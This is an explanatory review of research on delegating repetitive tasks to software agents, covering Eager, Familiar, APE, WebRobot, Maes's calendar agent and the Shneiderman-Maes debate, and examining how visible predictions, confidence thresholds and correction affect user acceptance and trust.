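# Do users accept automation of repetitive tasks when they can see and correct the agent's predictions?

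## Delegation, trust and correction: what the studies measure

In delegated automation, a software agent carries out a task, or the rest of it, for the user and with the user's permission. Some agents watch a person do something repetitive, predict the next action and offer to take over. Researchers have built and tested them since the early 1990s, at first inside single programs and more recently as AI systems that operate a whole computer. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, gave the usual reason for letting users see and steer an agent's actions, which is that people need to feel in control, and that feeling depends partly on understanding what the agent does and partly on having confidence in it. On this view, an agent that shows its next step and accepts corrections should be easier to delegate to. Whether users delegate work to an agent is a separate question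 from whether they notice its mistakes.

### One task, four ways to do it

Suppose a user wants a numbered list of the subject lines of forty emails. By hand, the user has to open each message, copy the subject line, switch to the list, type a number and paste. At fifteen seconds a message, the job takes ten minutes.

A macro recorder saves the user's keystrokes and mouse clicks and replays them on command. In his introduction to the collection *Watch What I Do* (1993), Allen Cypher of Apple complained that such recorders are too literal. A macro recorded on the first email may type "1." in front of every subject, and if the first subject had three words, it may select only three words of a seven-word subject. If a window has moved since the recording, the clicks land on something else.

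In programming by demonstration, the user performs the task a few times and the software infers a general procedure from the examples, such as copying the whole subject of the next message, adding one to the number and pasting. The inference can be wrong because a few examples fit many rules. If the first two emails came from Anna, "copy every subject" and "copy every subject from Anna" fit equally well. McDaniel concludes that, for this reason, such systems must keep the user in control and informed.

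A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a browser. The user doesn't need to demonstrate the task. They can type "list the subjects of these forty emails", and the agent works out the clicks. It may also act on inferred intent, which is a goal it attributes to the user from behaviour or context without being told. For example, it might infer that the user wants such a list from an open inbox beside an empty document titled "Subjects". In his foreword to *Watch What I Do*, the computer scientist Alan Kay thought it an open question whether software could complete people's goals without being told them, and added that humans are not very good at reading each other's goals either.

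### Prediction, visibility, explanation and correctability

After the user has copied and numbered the subjects of two messages, the agent that learns from examples predicts that the user will copy the subject of the third message and put "3." in front of it. The software can make this prediction without showing it to anyone. Many agents also compute how certain the prediction is, and the designer can set a confidence threshold, the level of certainty above which the agent suggests or performs an action.

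An agent can make its prediction visible by showing what it expects to do before doing it, for instance by putting "3. Budget for May" in grey on the next empty line. The user can quickly compare this with what they intended, but the preview shows only one instance of a rule. A correct preview of line 3 doesn't show whether the agent will stop after the fortieth message or continue through the whole mailbox. Cypher (1991) acknowledged this limit of his own system in *Eager*. The system highlights the user's next action before taking over.

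An explanation gives the reason for an agent's prediction or action, such as "You copied the subjects of the last two messages in this folder." It can reveal the rule behind the preview, including a wrong one, such as "you are copying subjects from Anna". An agent can show a prediction without explaining it, or explain an action it never previewed, as when it fills in the list silently and gives its reasons at the end. Computer-use agents often combine previews and explanations in an action trace, a record of plans, steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent shows its user.

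Correctability is the user's ability to change what the agent does. It is separate from whether the agent previews or explains its actions. An agent can preview and explain every line without letting the user stop it, or offer an excellent undo command without previewing or explaining anything. A study that adds a preview, an explanation and an edit button all at once can therefore show that the combination works, but not which feature produced the effect.

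### Four moments of correction

A user can correct an agent before, during or after an action, or change how it will act in future, and each option has drawbacks.

Before the agent acts, the user can approve, edit or veto the action. The textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) reproduces a ten-step scale with these options in the middle: the computer suggests a single action, acts only if the human approves, or gives the human a set time to veto. Approving the forty subjects line by line, at two seconds each, takes eighty seconds, during which the user can't do anything else. Approving a plan once is quicker, but a plan such as "copy all subjects into a numbered list" leaves out the details that may go wrong. A timed veto takes the least time, but if the user is away, their silence counts as approval.

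To correct an agent while it is acting, the user has to interrupt it. This protects the work the agent has not yet reached, but someone has to keep watching, which is hard when the agent is usually right. Hornbæk and his co-authors trace this point to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". A bored supervisor gets tired or turns to other things, and is then less able to step in. Interrupting also leaves the job half finished. If the user stops the agent at line 17, they must work out which lines are correct before they or the agent can continue.

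The user can also undo or repair an action after the agent has taken it. This takes no effort when the agent was right, so it suits reliable agents and harmless tasks. It works only if the user notices the mistake and the action is reversible. A wrong line in a list is easy to delete, but forty emails sent to the wrong people can't be taken back. Norman therefore asked for both explicit permission before expensive or unwanted actions and a way for the user to trace the sequence of acts and undo any of them.

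The user can teach the agent to leave out the "Fwd:" at the start of forwarded subjects in future runs. This takes effort now and helps only if the task recurs. The agent has to generalise from the correction, as it did from the examples, and it can generalise wrongly from either. It might remove every word before a colon, not just "Fwd:", and the user would discover the mistake on the next run.

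Norman expected that people would at first want to know every action an agent took for them, but that full reports would annoy them once they trusted it. He also suspected that they would always want the option of a complete report, much as people like to be able to check a bank statement even though they seldom find a mistake.

### Acceptance, reliance and trust

Acceptance is the user's choice to let the agent act. Researchers measure it by behaviour (the user clicks "finish the list") or by stated willingness (the user ticks "I would use this"). Reliance is how far the user follows the agent's output or actions. A user can accept the agent's offer to finish a forty-line list, then follow it on thirty lines and overrule it on ten.

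*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, defines trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. It places trust in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. For example, a user believes that the agent copied the first lines correctly, feels inclined to trust it, intends to let it finish, and then does or does not click. Other factors also affect behaviour, so a person may trust the agent and still type the list because setting the agent up takes longer, or because they have more confidence in their own typing. Conversely, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a user who does not trust a system highly may still have to rely on it.

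Lee and See's central concept is calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the automation's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) reviewed how human operators deal with automation and called the associated behaviours misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped.

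If an agent gets each subject right 90% of the time, about 36 of the forty lines will be correct and four will be wrong. This example assumes that copying or repairing a line by hand takes fifteen seconds, checking one takes three, and the user makes no mistakes.

| What the user does | Time spent | Wrong lines left |
|---|---|---|
| Checks nothing | Almost none | 4 |
| Checks every line and repairs the wrong ones | 3 minutes | 0 |
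| Redoes everything | 10 minutes | 0 |

If the list matters, a user who checks nothing is misusing the agent, treating it as perfect when it is 90% accurate. Redoing the whole list is disuse, because it treats the agent as worthless and takes seven minutes longer than checking its work.

A user who checks nothing may be acting sensibly if the list does not matter much. Let *p* be the chance that a line is wrong, *c* the time it takes to check it, *r* the time it takes to repair it and *L* the time lost if the mistake stays in. Checking is worthwhile when *p*(*L* − *r*) is greater than *c*, that is, when *L* is greater than *r* + *c*/*p*. With the figures above, a mistake must waste more than 15 + 3/0.1 = 45 seconds to make checking worthwhile. In a private reading list it may well waste less. Lee and See cite Neville Moray's argument that an operator who sometimes fails to check may be striking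 the best balance between the effort of monitoring and the probability of failure. At 99% accuracy the threshold rises to 315 seconds, so a sensible user of a more accurate agent checks only where mistakes would cause serious trouble.

An average also doesn't show where the mistakes are. Suppose eight of the forty subject lines begin with "Fwd:", and the agent gets four of those wrong but copies the other 32 correctly. It is still right 90% of the time. A user who has learned that the mistakes occur only in "Fwd:" lines can find them all by checking eight lines, which takes 24 seconds. Lee and See call such trust specific because it applies to particular functions or situations instead of the whole system. Visible predictions and explanations could be most useful here, by helping the user decide which lines to check.

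Automation bias is one cause of misuse. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined the term, and *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes their definition, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the example, the user sees "3. Budget for May" in grey and assumes it is correct because it is on the screen, without looking at the email. Showing a prediction therefore lets the user check it but can also discourage checking. One cause of disuse is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than a person. Forecasting experiments have examined this aversion in detail.

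### Three outcomes, and three kinds of evidence

A study that counts only acceptances can rank a worse version of the agent above a better one. If two versions are each right on 36 of 40 lines, and users of the first accept all 40 while users of the second reject the four wrong ones, the second is plainly better despite its lower acceptance rate. High acceptance can also come from a default setting, hurry, the lack of an alternative or the agent's pleasant manner. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust", and to examine human-like features such as synthetic speech with that in mind.

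Studies need to measure separately whether people accept the automation, whether they catch its errors, and whether the work becomes more accurate or faster. None of these outcomes guarantees another. A user may catch a mistake but be unable to correct it, or catch nothing and still get a perfect list because the agent made no mistakes.

Dzindolet and colleagues measure misuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid is wrong, and disuse as the probability that a person errs when the aid is right. A user who checks nothing scores 1 on misuse and 0 on disuse. A user who redoes the whole list without a mistake scores 0 on both, so the measure doesn't capture the ten minutes spent redoing it. The measure suits tasks in which people working alone make many mistakes, but studies of clerical work also need to measure time.

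*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat trust calibration and appropriate reliance as different ideas but measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow an AI's predictions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, adds that much empirical work still asks people for one overall trust rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and actual capability. A rating of six out of seven may be fair for a good agent but is too high for a poor one.

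The setting matters as much as the scale. Stated preferences are easy to collect, but someone who ticks "I would let it finish the list" risks nothing by doing so. A laboratory experiment records real behaviour, and the experimenter knows which lines are wrong and can therefore score error detection. But the emails belong to the experimenter, mistakes have no consequences after the session, and the session ends before the novelty wears off or the agent first fails badly. Months of real use show how people respond to consequences and form habits, but people who dislike the agent drop out, tasks differ from user to user, and often nobody has recorded the right answers. Long-term use therefore provides the best evidence about acceptance but often the weakest about undetected errors, while a good experiment has the opposite strengths.

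The first question about the systems and experiments from 1991 onwards is whether people hand over repetitive work more readily when they can see the agent's predictions, read its reasons and correct it. The second is whether they then allow the agent's correct actions and stop its wrong ones.

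## Eager: highlighting the next action before taking over

Eager ran with HyperCard, a Macintosh program for keeping information on "cards" grouped into "stacks". It worked in the background, comparing each new action with the user's earlier ones. Other systems for programming by demonstration required more from the user. With Metamouse, David Maulsby's assistant for a simple drawing program, the user had to mark where an example began, answer questions about it, and approve or reject every action. Cypher wanted Eager to intrude as little as possible, so it never prompted the user for information. It coloured the item it predicted the user would choose next, and the user confirmed the prediction by choosing that item.

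### The message list, step by step

Cypher demonstrates Eager on the task described earlier, making a numbered list of email subjects, with each message on its own card. After the user copies and numbers two subjects by hand and moves to the third message, a small icon appears and the subject line turns green.

Before Eager copies anything, the user copies the third subject by hand and goes to the list. There, Eager first predicts that they will type "3." and then predicts that they will paste. At each step the user can see whether the prediction matches what they were about to do. If they do something else, Eager uses that action to revise its program. Checking the predictions takes no extra work, because the user is doing the task anyway.

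By the fourth message, the user has still performed every action themselves and has seen several correct predictions in a row. They click the icon and choose "Finish The Task" from a box. Eager then writes a program in HyperCard's scripting language that copies the remaining subjects and stops at the end of the stack.

### How Eager generalised, and where it gave up

Eager looked for two actions that were the same kind of command, such as copying text, and that acted on things that fitted a pattern. It treated the second action as the start of a loop's second round, and everything from the first action up to that point as the first round. It then compared each new action with its counterpart in the first round. If every pair fitted a pattern, the icon appeared.

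In the demonstration, the first subject, "Trial info", was words 2 to 3 of its line, and the second, "Some more good ideas", was words 2 to 5. HyperCard also reported that the lines had three and five words, so Eager could work out that the user wanted everything from the second word to the last, which a macro recorder could not have done.

In numbers, Eager looked for constants, consecutive integers and evenly spaced sequences, and it allowed for small inaccuracies. Cypher's example is 50, 72, 91, which Eager matched to 20*i* + 30 for *i* = 1, 2, 3, a formula that gives 50, 70 and 90. This tolerance helped with screen positions, since people rarely place buttons exactly. Eager split text into words, numbers, punctuation and spaces, then looked for alphabetical or numerical order, changes in capitals or spacing, and known sequences such as the days of the week or roman numerals. When users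 moved between cards, Eager compared only the card they ended on in each round, so they could press "Next" several times in one round and jump with "Last" in another.

Eager could not handle conditionals ("copy the subject only if the message is unread"), loops inside other loops, or repetitions spread over days. It also could not leave a step to the user's judgement. Cypher's example was deleting the names of people who are no longer friends, where no pattern in the data would reveal the rule. If an action didn't match its counterpart, Eager treated the task as non-repetitive, even though the user might have been following a rule with an exception. Cypher thought that Eager worked partly because its scope was so narrow. Allowing for exceptions and judgement would have created many more ways to interpret the same few examples.

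The highlighting couldn't show where a loop would end, so Eager stopped at the end of the smallest structure that contained the items, such as the stack that held the message cards. Cypher wanted to spare users the shock of expecting an agent to empty one folder and then watching it delete every document on the disk.

### Seven first-time users

In the original paper's study, seven people each did three repetitive tasks. Nobody told them anything about Eager. Three clicked the icon as soon as it appeared. Another three noticed it but carried on by hand for several steps before clicking. The last did everything by hand. Comments from the three who waited suggest that they had worked out what the green meant. One said, "It's almost as if it's suspecting what I want to do."

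The participants performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly in HyperCard, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17. It did so even though participants used different strategies and some changed method halfway or overshot a card and went back. Cypher does not report how many of the automated runs did what the user wanted, or whether anyone noticed any that went wrong.

Six of seven people accepted Eager, a high rate given that nobody had mentioned the agent to them. The study doesn't establish that highlighting was the reason, because it didn't include a version of Eager without highlighting for comparison, and half of those who accepted had not waited to check a prediction.

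A few participants missed the icon, especially against a busy background, and some didn't connect it with the green items. The icon originally showed a man in a chair who clapped when he had anticipated a round correctly, and people couldn't see what he had to do with repetitive tasks. Cypher replaced him with a green, animated cat. Eager had also sometimes offered help after detecting a trivial pattern, so Cypher made it wait for two complete rounds, or three if the pattern was very simple.

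### Discomfort when Eager took over

Cypher was most struck that all the participants were uncomfortable with giving up control when Eager took over. One of the seven never clicked, so "all" must mean either the six who did or all seven, including one who was uneasy at the prospect. He does not say how he measured the discomfort. Six people handed over the work despite their discomfort, so counting clicks alone would not have revealed it.

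He changed Eager to save a copy of any stack it was going to modify, so the user could recover from a wrong run. He also added a stepping mode, in which Eager paused before each action until the user confirmed it.

Both changes gave users more power to correct Eager without making its predictions more visible, which suggests Cypher thought the trouble was a lack of control. Users could see from the highlighting what would happen, but once the program was running, it didn't pause for them to object, and they had no earlier version to go back to. A user who had watched ten correct predictions could still reasonably worry about the eleventh action. Lack of control is the most natural explanation for the discomfort, though a test with seven people can't rule out others. They may also have been uneasy because an unexplained character had appeared on the screen and started to operate their computer.

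Stepping mode is slow. Suppose the user has done three of forty messages by hand and each remaining one takes five actions, from opening the message to pasting its subject. The user must then confirm 185 actions. At two seconds each, this takes about six minutes, against about nine minutes to finish the list by hand, so stepping mode loses most of the time that automation would save. The saved copy avoids this delay but, like any undo, depends on the user noticing the mistake.

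Barbara Staudt Lerner's Lantern, a 1989 system, customised a program's interface for its user. According to Cypher, it made changes without asking for consent and abandoned a change if it detected the user undoing the effects. Users had no offer to accept, so Lantern avoided the moment of takeover that troubled Eager's users. But it treated users who disliked a change and didn't know how to undo it the same as users who were happy with it.

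In *Automating iterative tasks with programming by demonstration*, Paynter (2000) says that no users of Familiar reported such discomfort or a loss of control. Familiar, his own system, extended Eager's approach to ordinary Macintosh programs. In August 1998, ten volunteers learned to use it from a tutorial, then tried it on two long jobs: copying a calendar into 221 spreadsheet cells, and converting 63 images from one format to another, at about fifteen actions an image. Paynter attributes their response to three things: they had already practised with the programs, the jobs were tedious enough to make help welcome, and using Familiar was optional.

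That explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. Eager appeared unannounced, whereas Familiar's users had been through a tutorial and deliberately taught it the task. The version of Familiar they used also predicted one step at a time until they asked for a full round. Any of these differences could have made the takeover easier to accept.

### Choosing a tool whose end is visible

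Participants did not always want to use Familiar. For the last version of each job, Paynter let them choose between Familiar and multiple selection, the ordinary method of selecting many items and applying one command to all of them. Some participants did the job, and others who were short of time explained how they would do it.

| Job | Participants | Chose multiple selection | Chose Familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
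| Calendar | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Image conversion | 9 | 7 | 9 |

Some people used both tools, and one of the three who tried Familiar on the calendar gave it up. Everyone used Familiar for the images because multiple selection couldn't save a file in a new format. Apart from that step and the ones next to it, participants chose Familiar for one part of the image job and multiple selection for nineteen. The order of the tasks should have favoured Familiar, since participants had just used it on the same jobs.

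One reason was that Familiar was slow, and its predictions sometimes arrived too late to be useful. Two experienced participants also said they preferred multiple selection and AutoFill, the spreadsheet feature that continues a series when the user drags a selection over more cells, because they knew exactly what data would be entered and could see where it would end. Paynter found this revealing because AutoFill shows only the starting values, the last cell and the last value, not all the data it will enter.

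Eager showed the next action and Familiar the next step or round, but neither showed the final step. Someone making a list of forty subjects may be more reassured by seeing "40." beside the final message than "4." beside the fourth, because it shows that the run will reach the end of the list and stop there. It would not reveal any errors in between.

The participants also misjudged what Familiar could do. One taught it to copy a block of seven weekdays and expected it to split the block when a month ended partway through a week. Familiar could not do this, and its correct predictions up to that point would not have revealed the limit.

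### Predictions that nobody checked

The three people who clicked on Eager at once did so before its visible predictions could help them. They may have trusted it, or they may have been curious about a new icon and not known what clicking it would do. Cypher thought the behaviour significant and planned a field study to see whether experienced users would keep invoking Eager without checking it first. Cypher also planned to measure how often people performed tasks that Eager could automate, how often it did something other than what they intended, and how they reacted.

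The field study seems never to have been published. Cypher's list of publications about Eager includes a 1989 Apple technical report on a user study and a 1994 magazine article on evaluation in product development, but no field study. The evidence on Eager therefore covers only first encounters and does not show whether the discomfort or the unchecked clicking would have faded with use.

One participant in the Familiar study accepted a wrong prediction without checking it while he was teaching the system to upload his converted images. The resulting program uploaded the same file sixty times instead of each file once. He made the same mistake in the next version of the job. Paynter had not told him about the first error, and he never found out about either.

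The prediction was on the screen both times. Paynter blames the man's hurry, his inexperience with computers, his naive trust in Familiar and his poor understanding of its predictions, which it displayed in the scripting language AppleScript. Eight of the ten participants said they understood the AppleScript, although four of them had stumbled over the spreadsheet's terms at first. The man was one of the other two. He might have noticed the mistake more easily if a green highlight had marked the wrong file, because a highlight appears on the file itself and can be understood without knowing a scripting language.

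The version he used had no explanations, and the only way to correct a prediction was to demonstrate the step again. Paynter later added explanations and a way to reject a prediction directly, but his user study covers only the earlier version, so it can't show whether these additions would have prevented the sixty uploads.

### Deciding when to make an offer

Eager could detect a repetitive task only if the user did two rounds of it in a row. In *Learning Users' Habits to Automate Repetitive Tasks*, Ruvini and Dony object that users often do other work between rounds. A programmer might back up one piece of code, work on something else and then back up a second piece. Ruvini and Dony's system APE, an assistant inside a programming environment for the Smalltalk language, could link the two backups and offer to back up the rest.

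An agent that looks for repetitions among unrelated actions finds many more occasions to interrupt. APE therefore learned one set of patterns from the user's history to predict when the user was about to start a repetitive task, and another to predict which task it would be. After each action, APE checked the first set and looked for a task to suggest only if one of those patterns matched.

Ruvini and Dony tested this on ten recordings of students' work, each 2,000 actions long. They trained APE on one part of a recording and compared its suggestions with what the student did in another part. It correctly suggested 63% of the repetitive tasks. It also made an unneeded suggestion at 18% of the actions that did not lead into a repetitive task. Learning when to make suggestions reduced the unneeded ones without losing correct ones. Matching on longer stretches of the user's history increased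 both correct and unneeded suggestions, so a designer still has to choose between missing tasks and bothering the user, as when setting a confidence threshold.

At 18 per cent, APE could make up to 18 unneeded suggestions in 100 actions. According to the paper, 100 actions take about six minutes, so that is up to one unneeded suggestion roughly every twenty seconds. APE displayed its suggestions quietly in a separate window, which the user could ignore.

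Of fifty master's students who could use APE during a Smalltalk course, roughly 70% watched its suggestion window for about ten minutes and then forgot it. They said that nothing outside the window signalled a new suggestion, and that suggestions written as sequences of actions were hard to read. The other 30% learned which suggestions APE made regularly and when, so they only needed to glance at the window at those moments.

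Users could read APE's predictions, but Eager put its green highlight where users were already looking, on the item they were about to select. This suggests that a prediction's position matters a lot. However, nobody compared the two displays directly, and the students who used APE were Smalltalk beginners with many other things to watch.

### Approving a few steps before automation starts

*WebRobot* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that automates repetitive work on websites in three phases. First, the user demonstrates some actions. The system then predicts the next actions one at a time and carries out each one only if the user accepts it. After a few approvals, it takes over the rest. The user can interrupt at any point and go back to demonstrating. If the examples fit more than one next action, WebRobot shows the options and the user picks one.

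In WebRobot's running example, a user wants the address and phone number of every Subway sandwich shop near each postcode on a list. She enters the first postcode, clicks the search button and copies the details of two shops. WebRobot predicts the next item to copy, and after she approves a couple of predictions, it copies the rest of the page. It stops there because she hasn't yet shown it how to go further. She clicks "next page" and copies the first few shops, and WebRobot finishes that page too. When she clicks "next page" again, it infers that it should go through all the pages. When she enters the second postcode, it infers the whole job, which has three nested loops, whereas Eager could not handle any nested loop.

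WebRobot gives the user some of what Eager's green highlight left out. She sees it stop at the end of a page before it works through all the pages, and it extends the task only after she has demonstrated more. She also approves far fewer actions than in Eager's stepping mode. But she can no longer veto each later action, and the steps she approved won't include an exception that first appears on the fortieth page.

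Approving the next step also can't resolve every ambiguity. Dong and colleagues tried WebRobot on 76 tasks from a web-automation forum. In 59 of them, it found more than one program that fit the examples, and in one case 101. Only 21 of the 59 produced more than one prediction for the next action. In the other 38, the programs always predicted the same next action, so approving it could not have distinguished between them. Some may have been equivalent in practice, and others may have differed only later in the task.

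After watching tutorials and repeating practice tasks, eight undergraduates each used WebRobot on five tasks and automated all five. They demonstrated 6 to 10 actions per task, which took about 17 seconds on average for copying from a single page and 64 seconds for tasks that also involved entering data. All eight resolved ambiguities through the interface, and their comments were favourable.

The participants had four years of programming experience on average, so their results are weak evidence about the non-experts for whom Dong and colleagues designed the system. When a participant clicked the wrong thing, the researchers helped them restart, which makes the perfect completion rate less impressive. The study also did not compare the system with a version that skipped the approvals. It shows that programmers will accept this way of handing over a task and can complete tasks with it. It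 does not report how often they approved a wrong prediction, or whether approving the first steps made them watch the later ones less closely.

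## Two calendar agents: acting only when confident enough

Eager looked for a loop that it could finish, but meeting invitations don't form one. They arrive one at a time over weeks, and the right reply depends on who is asking, what the meeting is about and what else the user has to do that day. For each invitation, an agent must decide whether to reply by itself, suggest a reply or leave it to the user. Two research systems of the 1990s made this kind of decision with confidence thresholds that the user could change.

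### Predicting a reply from similar invitations

Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes built the earlier agent at the MIT Media Lab and described it in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (1992). The agent watches how its user replies to meeting invitations. The user can accept, decline, ask for another time or agree to attend part of the meeting. The agent stores each reply with the situation in which the user gave it, recorded as 32 details about the meeting, any conflicting meetings, and the user's schedule for that day and week.

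When a new invitation arrives, the agent finds the five most similar situations in its memory and predicts a reply from what the user did in them. Unlike systems for programming by demonstration, it never turns the examples into a general rule.

The agent measures how similar two situations are by comparing them detail by detail, multiplying each difference by a weight and adding up the results. The total is the distance between the two situations. The agent calculates both the differences and the weights from the user's history. Two values of a detail count as close if the user has tended to respond to them in the same way, so eight and nine o'clock are close for someone who declines meetings at both times. A detail gets a large weight if its value in the new invitation has usually come with the same reply.

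Suppose a user accepts every invitation from her director, whatever the hour. When the director invites her again, the agent gives the organiser's name a large weight and the hour a small one. It therefore treats an eight o'clock meeting with the director last month as a close match for one at three o'clock today. For an invitation from a student, the hour may matter more than the name. Kozierok and Maes proposed recalculating the weights overnight, because the computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

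### The confidence formula

The agent also computes its confidence in each prediction. Let *d*₁ be the distance to the nearest situation in which the user gave the predicted reply, and *d*₂ the distance to the nearest one in which the user did something else. Among the five most similar situations, the agent ignores any that are further away than a fixed maximum. Of the rest, *n*₁ had the predicted reply and *n*₂ had a different one, and *t* is their total. On the most natural reading of the definitions, the formula is:

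confidence = (1 − (*d*₁/*n*₁) ÷ (*d*₂/*n*₂)) × *t*/5

The first factor is high when the examples supporting the prediction are closer and more numerous than those against it. The second factor lowers the confidence when the agent has seen few similar situations. A negative result counts as zero. The published description appears to contain two errors. It defines *n*₂ as the minimum of 1 and the number of contrary examples, but the formula makes sense only if *n*₂ is at least 1. It also describes the result as negative when *d*₁/*n*₁ is the smaller of the two ratios, but *d*₁/*n*₁ must be the larger.

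The agent compares its confidence with two thresholds. Above the "tell-me" threshold, it suggests the reply, which the user can take or ignore. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it sends the reply without asking. In the examples below, the user has set these thresholds at 0.3 and 0.8 for accepting a meeting, and the agent predicts "accept" each time.

| | Weekly group meeting | Meeting with a visitor | Lunchtime seminar |
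|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example of accepting (*d*₁) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Examples of accepting (*n*₁) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Nearest example of another reply (*d*₂) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Examples of another reply (*n*₂) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Examples close enough to count (*t*) | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Confidence | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0 |
| What the agent does | Accepts | Suggests accepting | Makes no suggestion |

For the group meeting, *d*₁/*n*₁ is 2/4 = 0.5 and *d*₂/*n*₂ is 8, so the first factor is 1 − 0.5/8 = 0.94. All five examples are close enough to count, so the second factor is 1. For the visitor, the first factor is 1 − 1.33/6 = 0.78. One of the five examples is too far away to count, so the second factor is 4/5 and the result is 0.78 × 4/5 = 0.62.

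A single contrary example can keep the agent from acting on its own. If the user had once declined a meeting very similar to the weekly one, at a distance of 2 instead of 8, the confidence would fall from 0.94 to 0.75. The agent would then suggest accepting and wait for the user to respond.

### Thresholds, reasons and corrections

Users set the thresholds separately for each action. They can choose a higher do-it threshold for replies that are harder to take back, such as declining an invitation from the director. They can also restrict automatic replies to meetings that are at least a certain time away, so they have time to notice a mistake before it matters. To help users choose, Kozierok and Maes planned to show each of them a graph of the agent's past predictions, with its confidence in each and whether it was right.

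The agent explains a prediction by pointing to past examples. It might show the user that she accepted last Tuesday's meeting with the same people, and list the similarities between the two meetings. She can then spot a bad match, such as when the agent cites a meeting with the director as its reason for accepting one with a salesman. She needs no technical knowledge to do this, unlike the man who had to read Familiar's predictions in AppleScript.

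The agent keeps a report of the replies it sends without asking, and the user can open this report at any time. It resembles Norman's bank statement, which is available to everyone but probably read by few. *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) describes how a user can go through the report and tell the agent not to repeat an action.

The user can also correct the agent by ignoring its suggestion and replying differently, which adds the right reply to its memory. After a wrong prediction, the agent explains its reasoning and asks whether it gave too much or too little importance to a person or topic. For example, if it predicted that she would decline but she accepted because the organiser matters to her, it raises that organiser's rating. How much it raises the rating depends on how much more favourable her reply was than the predicted one.

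Users can also teach an agent with invented examples. Maes and Kozierok describe this for a companion agent that files email. The user creates a message with only the sender's name filled in and drags it to a folder. The empty fields match anything, so the agent learns to file all messages from that sender there. The researchers had not settled how much weight to give such examples relative to real ones.

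The agent adds a reply to its memory only after the user approves it. If she never opens the report, the agent would learn nothing from its automatic replies and could keep repeating the same mistake.

### A test with simulated users

To test several months of scheduling quickly, Kozierok and Maes invented a research group made up of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, mostly based on those of real people. They then wrote a series of invitations and decided how each person would respond. Seven agents predicted the responses as the invitations came in.

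The agents made fewer mistakes over time, and their confidence rose for correct predictions but stayed low for wrong ones. Kozierok and Maes reported these results in graphs without stating error rates, and left out each agent's first five predictions as essentially random. The agents also had to agree on a time for the whole group on two occasions, and both times they found one that everyone could accept. The second was inconvenient for two people, but a manual check found nothing better.

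This is reasonable evidence that the method can learn consistent habits. Real users are less consistent, and Maes and Kozierok expected their agents to take longer to learn real users' habits. They had begun testing the calendar agent on people in their own office, but the 1993 paper contains no results from those tests.

Both papers claim that users can build up trust in an agent that learns gradually, as they see its predictions improve, come to understand how it makes them, and delegate a little more at a time. The experiment could not test this claim because its users were invented, so they could not trust an agent or decide whether to delegate. The claim rested only on argument in 1993. It is plausible, though a long run of correct suggestions could also encourage automation bias.

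### Shneiderman and Maes on control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had argued that users would feel a loss of control and understanding if they were given a sophisticated, autonomous agent from the start. Maes and Kozierok had their agent learn gradually partly to answer this objection. Shneiderman and Maes debated the matter at two conferences in 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts.

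Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which users point at visible objects and immediately see the effect of each small, reversible action. He wanted users to understand the display, predict what the system would do and take responsibility for the result. Responsibility mattered most to him, and he feared that talk of intelligent agents would obscure it. A press release from ACM (1997), the computing society, summarised his side of the debate as the view that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

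He argued that people who can't predict an automatic system will switch it off when they most need it, as had happened in cockpits and nuclear control rooms. He also doubted that an agent could anticipate everything a person might notice. When his group plotted 4,700 records of young offenders on one screen, they saw lines of dots that nobody had known to look for. These turned out to be groups of young people arrested together in drug raids.

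Maes replied that users have too much to do to handle everything themselves, and that some tasks aren't worth doing even with a perfect interface. She would not repair her own car however good the tools were, and she didn't mind giving a mechanic control over the details if the work was satisfactory. She saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation, and thought users should always be able to bypass them. She limited her claim to tasks in which mistakes do little harm, such as recommending a web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that were always right.

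By then Maes and Shneiderman agreed on much. Maes said that designers of agents had learned "the hard way" to pay attention to understanding and control, and Shneiderman said that her closing slide could have been his. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software as long as it worked out of sight and the user could still predict its behaviour, as with a car engine that adjusts its own fuel mixture.

Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about how much unpredictability a user can accept in exchange for less work. Maes had described Shneiderman's autofocus camera as a sort of agent. A colleague took pictures with that camera during the debate, and almost all of them were blurred. The camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and he had not known to put the speakers there. Shneiderman concluded that people need some knowledge of an agent to use it well.

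The meeting agent's thresholds answer only part of his objection. A user can raise the do-it threshold to make automatic replies rarer and probably safer. She still can't easily predict which invitations will exceed it, because that depends on 32 details, on weights that change overnight and on a memory that drops old examples. The explanations help her understand a decision once the agent has made it, but to predict the next one she would need to learn how the agent tends to decide.

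Shneiderman asked designers to report on "real users doing real tasks". Neither he nor Maes presented an experiment comparing an agent with direct manipulation on the same task, so their debate clarified the disagreement but did not settle it.

### LookOut: deciding from costs and benefits

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research responded to this debate by trying to combine the two approaches in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He built LookOut on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opens a message, LookOut estimates the probability that they will want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on this estimate, it does nothing, asks whether they would like help, or goes ahead without asking.

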